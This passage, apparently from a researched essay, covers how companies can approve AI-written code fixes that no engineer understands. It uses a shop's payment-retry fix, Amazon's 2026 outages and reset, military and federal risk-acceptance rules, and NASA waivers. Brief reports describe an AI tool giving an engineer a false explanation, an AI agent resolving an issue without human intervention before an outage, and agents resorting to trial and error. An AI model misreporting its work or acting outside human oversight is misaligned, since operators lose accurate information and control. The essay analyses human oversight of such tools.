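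Releasing a change to a few users first makes $s$ smaller, which limits how many people a common fault can harm, but somebody still has to watch the right figure. If the change applied to one order in a hundred, about four customers a day would retry after a refusal. Five failed retries in a row would happen by chance only 3% of the time, so the shop could spot the problem in little more than a day, but only if it counted retries. A small release can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 10,000, a week at one order in a hundred has only about a 7% chance of including even one case.

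Automatic rollback makes $t$ smaller. A program monitors figures such as the error rate and restores the old version when one of them looks wrong. But the program won't roll back the retry fix if it counts stored refusals as ordinary declined cards.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Rollback restores only the code. It does not reverse payments already sent or recover deleted records, and the old version may be unable to read records that the new one wrote. The shop can refund a double charge, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. Bodkin and colleagues give an example from AI research, where a flaw that gets into a trained model may force a company to train it again, if anyone detects the flaw.

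For such effects, the company has to control the action itself. It can run the new version beside the old one and have it log charges instead of sending them. It can mark records as deleted and erase them a month later. It can make a backup and practise restoring it before the release. If it can do none of these, even a very small release puts the customers in it at risk.

Isolation limits how far a fault can spread. For example, the payment service might have no access to customers' addresses, and a separate program might limit how many charges it can send a minute. That limit would contain a runaway retry loop, but neither measure would help the customer with the declined card, because that harm comes from the service's normal operation. Isolation also fails when the code has wider permissions than anyone realised.

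### Fewer changes, other readers and simpler code

Smaller changes are easier to read, and they make the cause easier to find when something goes wrong. But keeping a change small doesn't limit the harm it can do. The retry fix, for example, is only one line. A tool can also split a large redesign into twenty small changes that each look harmless.

A cap on the number of changes limits how many unverified ones go into use. The company can base the cap on how long checking takes. An engineer who needs half a day to prepare for each high-harm fix can check at most ten in a five-day week, if she does nothing else. A cap works badly if urgent fixes wait behind trivial ones, or if engineers bundle several changes together to stay under it.

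An independent reviewer can protect customers from a fault that one engineer misses, but a second engineer who has never dealt with declined cards will probably miss it too. The shop would do better to ask someone who knows payments, even if that person works elsewhere. For instance, the card processor's staff can say how long the processor keeps keys.

The company can also replace a component with one that people can follow. The 2026 guide describes a senior engineer who asked about each AI-written solution, "Could I debug this at 2 AM if it fails in production?" If he couldn't, he had to understand it better or make it simpler. The shop could drop its automatic retries and, when a response gets lost, check with the processor whether the charge went through before doing anything else. Engineers would have fewer rules to know, but checkout would be slower at busy times. The replacement is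 also a large change, so somebody has to verify it first.

Refusing the fix prevents any harm from it but leaves the original fault in place. For the shop, refusing is an easy choice because the fault makes a few customers a week pay twice, and they can get a refund, while the fix could turn away 200 customers a day.

### What Amazon did in 2026

Amazon tried several of these measures together. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail site had four severe outages in one week in March. The one on 5 March lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices.

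Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect customers, according to internal documents that Business Insider reported and NDTV summarised. For each change, engineers had to get reviews from two people, record the change in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". He also promised longer-lasting safeguards, some using fixed rules and some using AI.

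AI's part in the outages remains in dispute. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times said it had seen two versions of a document for an internal meeting. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents, the case of the outdated wiki, involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. It blamed its own systems for letting an engineer's mistake spread too far, and pointed out that the newspaper had corrected some of its claims.

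The parties also disagree about approvals. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, repeats the Financial Times's claim that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing a new approval rule for people who use AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both that denial and the reset. The denial and the reset are compatible if the reset covered every change to the critical systems, with or without AI.

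Amazon has a commercial interest in AI's reputation, and the other accounts rest on leaked documents, so outsiders can't settle how much AI contributed. Judging by the reported figures, it probably wasn't the main problem. NDTV links Amazon's AI assistant to an outage on 2 March that lost about 120,000 orders. The outage on 5 March lost 6.3 million, and according to the documents, it resulted from a change that someone released without the formal documentation and approval process. A second reviewer can't help if engineers can bypass the review. Amazon says AI wrote none of the code, but that doesn't rule out a role for AI, because by Amazon's own account an engineer acted on a tool's false explanation.

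An earlier, similar dispute concerned a December 2025 outage of a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their costs. Amazon blamed a role with misconfigured access and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack observes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer. It also quotes a senior Amazon employee, who told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that two such outages were foreseeable. Amazon says the second outage never happened.

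None of the reported measures tests whether the reviewers understand the system. Requiring two reviewers and a form would slow down the retry fix but might not reveal the stored refusals. The reset also had a fixed length, so it could end before anyone had relearned anything. The reports come from its first days, so they can't show whether it worked.

In an October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) tells Amazon's engineers to judge their work by its long-term results. Terkowitz concedes that these results can come late and are hard to separate from other trends. They are therefore a poor guide for someone who has to approve a fix today.

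### When leaving the fault is worse

One Friday evening, the card processor slows down and most of its responses get lost. The service now charges hundreds of customers an hour, some of them four times. Nobody available has passed the test, and refusing every change until Monday would do more harm than a bad fix.

The engineer should first look for a step she already understands, such as switching off the automatic retries or closing the checkout for an hour. Either would cost the shop sales, but she can predict the effects.

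If that isn't possible, she can approve the AI tool's fix as a temporary measure, if she can reverse it and the shop can repair its side effects. Before applying it, she saves a copy of the records, because a restart may erase evidence she'll need later. She also chooses a figure to watch, such as the share of payments that succeed. If that figure reveals the stored refusals, the shop can ask those customers to place a new order, which will have a new key. She shouldn't use the emergency to approve anything irreversible, such as a script that deletes duplicate orders, when she could copy the data and wait.

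She should also be wary of letting an agent keep trying. Law warns that an agent that can't find the cause may turn to trial and error. Every attempt changes the system she will later have to understand. Making one change at a time and noting each one keeps the system manageable to understand.

When the company approves the fix, it should set a deadline for understanding it. Two working days seems reasonable for payment code. By then somebody has to pass the test on the fix, replace it with one that people understand, or remove it. A timer shouldn't remove it automatically, because the processor might still be slow and the double charges would return while nobody was watching. If the deadline passes and the fix has to stay, a manager with the authority to accept the risk must do so in writing. The company should also count how often it approves emergency fixes this way. If it does so every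 week, these approvals are no longer exceptions, and the affected part of the system needs the full response to a failed test.

The best response depends on how the company lost the ability to check:

| How people lost the ability to check | Best response | Until that works |
|---|---|---|
| Too many changes are waiting | Cap the number of changes and make them smaller | Check the changes that could do the most harm first |
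| The change is too hard for anyone to follow | Ask for a simpler fix or component | Refuse it, or release it to a few users if the shop can repair the harm |
| The people who knew the system have left | Record its behaviour, rewrite the most dangerous parts by hand, and question former staff | Stop unverified changes to those parts |
| People knew the system but are out of practice | Predict before running, do some work without AI, and practise outages | Have someone still in practice review the changes |
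| Only one person knows, and she is often out of reach | Rotate a second person into the work | Wait for her, unless leaving the fault is worse |
| People rely on documents or AI explanations that are wrong | Compare them with what the system does and correct them | Treat them as guesses |

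## Accepting the risk in writing

On Tuesday evening, the shop reaches its deadline for understanding the emergency fix, and nobody has passed the test. The card processor is still losing answers, so removing the fix would bring back the double charges. The engineer has also noticed that since Friday, almost no customers who try again after a refused payment have succeeded. Normally, about half do. She can't tell whether the fix or the slow processor is responsible.

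If the fix stays, a manager has to accept the risk in writing. A written risk acceptance is a signed record in which a named person with authority accepts a stated residual risk for a stated time. Residual risk is the risk left after every planned safeguard is in place.

### Higher risks need higher signatures

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how military programmes deal with hazards. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version from September 2023 as current. Slides published by the NDIA, a US defence industry association, link the amendment to a plan for reducing harm to civilians.

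A team rates each hazard by how severe an accident could be and how likely it is. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, while a negligible one would cost less than $100,000. The team then uses a grid to combine the two ratings into a risk level. The risk is high if a fatal accident will probably happen at some point in a system's life, and serious if one is unlikely but possible. A possible death counts as a medium risk even at odds below about one in a million. A team can't record a hazard as eliminated just because it has trained people or put up warnings.

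The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, names the officials who may accept each level of risk:

| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must a representative of the users agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The acquisition executive of the military service or of the whole department | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of a programme executive officer, above the programme manager | Yes |
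| Medium or low | The programme manager | No formal agreement needed |

The users' representative must come from a level equal to the signer's, so that a general, for example, can't overrule a captain. During a test, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed to the risk.

The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the right official is willing to accept without more safeguards. No numerical threshold separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, so the decision depends heavily on who signs. A programme manager whose project is late has an obvious reason to accept a risk. An executive above her may have the same reason, but can more easily reallocate money or change the deadline.

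Officials have to sign before the programme exposes anyone to the hazard. The previous edition used the term "residual mishap risk" for what remained after a team had applied or exhausted every safeguard. NDIA slides link the current edition's removal of the term to a 2007 policy that requires acceptance before any exposure. The shop could make the mistake this policy prevents if the manager signs on Tuesday on the understanding that engineers will add a better alarm on Thursday. She would have accepted the risk that remains with the new alarm in place, but customers would face a greater risk until then.

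An acceptance also covers only the risk that people knew about when they signed. If accident reports or users' complaints later show that the risk is higher or lower, an official has to accept the revised risk.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

Using the grid requires a probability, which the Department of Defense concedes is rarely available for software. Engineers can estimate a mechanical part's reliability from its record of failures on other machines, but they can't use history in the same way for most software because it is written for one purpose.

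The standard therefore replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. Software that acts on its own, with no chance for anyone to step in, ranks highest. Software that only informs an operator's decision ranks much lower. The team combines this rank with the severity of the worst accident to get a criticality index, which determines the checks it must do. If it skips them or doesn't finish, the index also determines the risk level:

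| Criticality index | Checks required | Risk level if they are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | The same, without the analysis of code | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |

The programme manager then has to decide, on the record, whether to pay for the missing checks or prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept the risk. A team can't make a risk look small by not investigating it. The levels are still a convention, since a skipped analysis might have found nothing or something that destroys the aircraft.

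The shop could adopt this idea, but the military's scales would suit it badly. If an average order is worth $50, turning away 200 customers a day would cost $10,000 a day in sales. After ten days the loss would reach $100,000, which is only the second-lowest severity. The retry code acts on its own, so its index would be 3. With the checks incomplete, the risk would be medium, and the project manager could accept it in writing.

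The standard lets programmes adapt its scales with formal approval. A shop could keep the principle and use the test of understanding as its required check. If a fix needed the test and nobody passed, the shop would record the risk as high, even if everyone guessed it was small, and a director would decide whether to accept it.

### Permission that runs out

US federal agencies manage security and privacy risks in their computer systems with the Risk Management Framework. Its current version is *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018) from NIST, the US standards institute. A senior manager called the authorising official takes responsibility for running a system and accepts the risk on the agency's behalf. Others can do the preparation, but the official can't delegate the decision or the signature. The related security control, reproduced in ATO Pathways' *CA-6*, requires the official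 to authorise the system before it starts operating and the agency to update the authorisation at a set frequency.

The official reads an assessment of the system's safeguards and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the weaknesses the agency hasn't yet corrected, what it will do about them and by when. The official can approve a system with many uncorrected weaknesses, so the plan is useful only if someone checks whether the agency meets the dates.

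The signed decision lists any conditions on the system's use and has an end date or a review schedule. It may also name events that trigger an earlier review. When a new official takes over, she reviews the existing decision and, if she finds the risk acceptable, signs for it herself. A shop could easily overlook this step. If the director who accepted the retry fix changes jobs, her successor may not know the fix exists.

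Agencies can drop the end date on a risk acceptance if they monitor the system closely enough. As the software company Rise8 describes it, the official then keeps enough current knowledge to judge whether continued operation is acceptable. This is sensible when the official understands the system well enough to know which figures would reveal trouble. With an unexplained fix, she doesn't know which figures to watch, so the acceptance should always have an end date.

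### Chemical plants need a reason first

The rule for US chemical plants is stricter in one respect. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 standard on highly hazardous chemicals requires a written procedure for "management of change". Before a plant changes its equipment, chemicals, technology or operating procedures, it has to address the technical basis for the change, the effect on safety and health, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. It also has to train the affected workers before restarting that part of the plant. Replacing a part with one that meets the same specification is exempt.

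The usual example of what the rule prevents is the 1974 explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England. The company had removed a cracked reactor and joined the reactors on either side of it with a temporary pipe. The works engineer had left and the company hadn't replaced him. Staff drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated the forces on it. The pipe failed after about two months, and the explosion killed 28 people.

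Under the military standard, a sufficiently senior manager can accept a risk that nobody has analysed, provided the record shows that the analysis is missing. A chemical plant must address the technical basis for a change, meaning the reason it should work, before making it. "The double charges stopped" wouldn't count, because it describes a result. But the plant's rule doesn't specify how good the technical basis must be, so a hurried manager could write a poor one. The rule also suits plants that can usually stay shut while people think. The shop can't close so easily on a Friday evening, but it can write down the best explanation anyone has and mark it as unproven.

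### What the record should contain

The first entry should state what nobody understands, in enough detail for someone to investigate it. For example, "Nobody can explain why second attempts now fail" gives an engineer somewhere to start, while "The fix is complex" does not. The entry should also include the results of the failed test of understanding, since they show how much of the fix the team understood.

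The record then needs to state the worst credible harm and the safeguards that limit it. The military standard discourages relying on signs, procedures and training alone to guard against its two most severe kinds of accident. A promise to be careful likewise gives the shop's customers little protection.

It should also name the people exposed and whoever speaks for them. The signer should be able to stop the fix and should have to answer for the cost if it goes wrong, which usually rules out the engineer on duty. Finally, it needs an end date and a list of events that cancel the acceptance sooner. This is one for the retry fix:

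| Entry | Signed Tuesday, 18:00 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep the AI tool's retry fix in use for all orders |
| What nobody understands | Why almost no second attempts succeed after a refused payment, and what else changes when all charges for an order share a key. Three engineers took the test twice, and the best predicted three of five cases correctly |
| Best explanation, unproven | The processor recognises the shared key and doesn't charge again |
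| Why the fix can't simply go | Without it, the service charges hundreds of customers an hour more than once. Switching off retries would leave most orders unconfirmed |
| Worst credible harm | About 200 customers a day can't pay, or 600 by Friday. A few may pay the wrong amount |
| Safeguards | A message asking refused customers to place a new order, an hourly count of second attempts, a daily comparison with the processor's records, and someone on duty who can close the checkout |
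| Who is exposed | Customers. The head of customer service speaks for them and agrees, provided that the shop refunds any wrong charge within a day |
| Who signs | The operations director, who can close the checkout and whose budget pays for refunds |
| Ends | Friday, 18:00. If nobody has passed the test or produced a fix that someone understands, the director removes this one and keeps the checkout closed until the processor recovers |
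| Cancelled early by | A double charge under the new key, more than 450 failed second attempts in a day, any other change to the payment code, the processor's recovery, or a new operations director |

The limit of 450 is meant to catch a bad estimate. About 400 customers a day make a second attempt, so more failures than that would mean the fix was affecting people the shop hadn't counted.

The whole record takes perhaps half an hour to write. Much of its value comes from the entries that are hard to fill in. For example, if nobody can say who speaks for the customers, the shop has learned that the customers have no representative.

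### Can anyone sign for a risk that no one understands?

Bodkin and colleagues hold that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. If they are right, also getting the signature of a director who knows even less than the engineers would help little.

The director, though, is deciding that the shop can bear a certain loss for three days, not certifying that the fix works, and she can judge that without knowing what an idempotency key is. But the loss may be larger than estimated. The estimate of 200 customers a day assumes that the fix harms only people who try again after a refusal. The changed line handles all 10,000 daily orders, and an engineer who doesn't understand the service can't be sure that the other 9,600 are safe.

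The director can get a more reliable ceiling on the harm from what the service is able to do. If it can charge only the amount of an open order, it can't empty a customer's bank account, whatever the new line does. If it can charge any stored card for any amount, the worst credible harm is much larger, and she should refuse to sign until someone restricts the service. She still needs an engineer who knows the service's permissions, but those are easier to check than every consequence of a retry rule.

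US bank regulators have long-standing guidance on managing the risks of the models that banks use, such as those that score loans. Bodkin and colleagues report that the 2026 revision leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion doesn't forbid banks from using these systems, but it means the guidance doesn't give banks a tested way to accept their risks.

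### People who never agreed

The director's signature binds the shop, but it doesn't mean that a customer has agreed to anything. The military addresses this problem with a users' representative, but customers, unlike soldiers, don't already have a chain of command responsible for them. The head of customer service is a poor substitute because she works for the company, which wants to keep selling.

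The shop could put a notice at the checkout, but almost all the parents in the study by Ma and colleagues agreed to a privacy policy whether or not they had understood it, and shoppers will probably be no more careful. A notice helps most when it gives people something to do. For example, the notice "If your card is refused, please place a new order" lets a customer avoid the harm without understanding the risk.

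For small losses, promptly refunding customers may be better than asking for their consent. A customer who gets her money back the next day has a minor complaint, even though nobody asked her first. Refunds don't make up for an injury, and they do little for a customer who never learns that the shop owes her money. The shop therefore has to look for the people it harmed rather than wait for them to write in.

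### How exceptions become policy

On Friday, the director will be tempted to sign again because nothing terrible has happened, everybody is busy, and three more days seem no worse than the last three.

Small risks add up when people keep renewing them. Suppose a fix has a 2% chance of causing serious harm in any week. A director might reasonably accept that once. If she renews it every week for a year, the chance of at least one serious failure is

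$$1-(1-0.02)^{52} \approx 0.65$$

She has run a risk of 65% without ever agreeing to it. The weeks without harm also reassure her more than they should, because ten such weeks are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a weekly risk as high as 26%.

NASA's space shuttle is the best-documented case. In 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches because seals in the booster rockets had been damaged. The presidential commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in January 1986 found that NASA had waived the constraint six consecutive times before that flight, and that Challenger then flew without any record of a waiver.

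The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report gives figures for a later period. The shuttle had 4,222 components in the most critical category, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters, usually because it couldn't redesign or replace the part. It had left more than 36% of those waivers, over a thousand, unreviewed for ten years.

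Both investigations followed disasters, so their findings may be gloomier than those from an ordinary organisation would be. There seem to be few published figures from elsewhere. The Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023), a local supplement to its safety rules, requires one of its centres to keep a database of the safety risks that senior officials have accepted, so that headquarters can see their current status. Such a database could show how often officials renew an acceptance and how often they refuse.

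A shop can keep the same count in a spreadsheet. It could also require each renewal to have a more senior signature and a note of what the team has learned since the last one. If the entry for "what nobody understands" hasn't changed, nobody has used the time the first signature allowed. One renewal seems a reasonable limit. After that, the shop should remove the fix or treat its inability to explain it as a failure to maintain its own system.

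### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the person nearest an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having limited control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the system and its designers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that the plant had sent a signal to close a valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators received much of the blame for the accident.

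A written risk acceptance could easily shift the blame onto the engineer on duty. The company asks her to sign while she has thirty-nine other changes to check, and if she refuses, customers will keep paying twice. If the fix goes wrong, an investigator will find her signature first.

Defenders of written acceptance reply that a proper record prevents this. It places responsibility with someone who had the authority to stop, and shows that the engineers reported what they didn't know. Without a record, people may remember the meeting differently, and the most junior person there is likely to fare worst.

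The reply depends on whether the signer has real authority. An operations director who would lose her job for closing the checkout is still a crumple zone, because she takes the blame for a risk she couldn't realistically refuse. One check is to count her refusals. If she has signed forty acceptances and turned down none, either her engineers bring her only good cases or she can't say no. The record should also name whoever set the engineers' workload.

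### Where nobody should be able to sign

A company should refuse to accept an unexplained fix if nobody can put an upper limit on the harm it could cause, because the record would have no worst case and the signer would be agreeing to an unknown loss. It should also refuse if nobody would notice the harm or be able to stop it in time, because an end date and a list of events that would cancel the acceptance don't help if no one can see those events.

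An organization should refuse to accept the risk of a fix it can't check if the fix changes the safeguards that the acceptance relies on. For example, if an AI tool proposes an unexplained change to the program that counts a shop's failed payments, the shop can't cite that count as its protection against the change.

A manager can't sign away a legal duty either, such as the human oversight that Article 14 will require for some AI systems.

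Risks of death or serious injury are harder to justify accepting. The military accepts them routinely, with senior signatures and the agreement of someone who represents the people exposed. A company has a much weaker claim to accept them when its customers don't know about the risk. Suppose a hospital's drug pumps sometimes stop, and an AI tool proposes a fix that nobody can explain. If nurses can give the drugs another way, the hospital should refuse the fix. If they can't, refusing may kill patients too, so an absolute ban would be hard to defend. Each patient's doctors should then decide, with the patient or family if there is time, rather than a hospital manager accepting the risk for the whole ward.

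In most cases, the company will have an alternative that its engineers understand, though it will be slower or cost some sales. The company shouldn't be able to accept the risk in writing just to avoid those drawbacks. For example, once the processor recovers, the shop can go back to the old line and its occasional refunds, so the recovery cancels the record even if Friday is still two days away.
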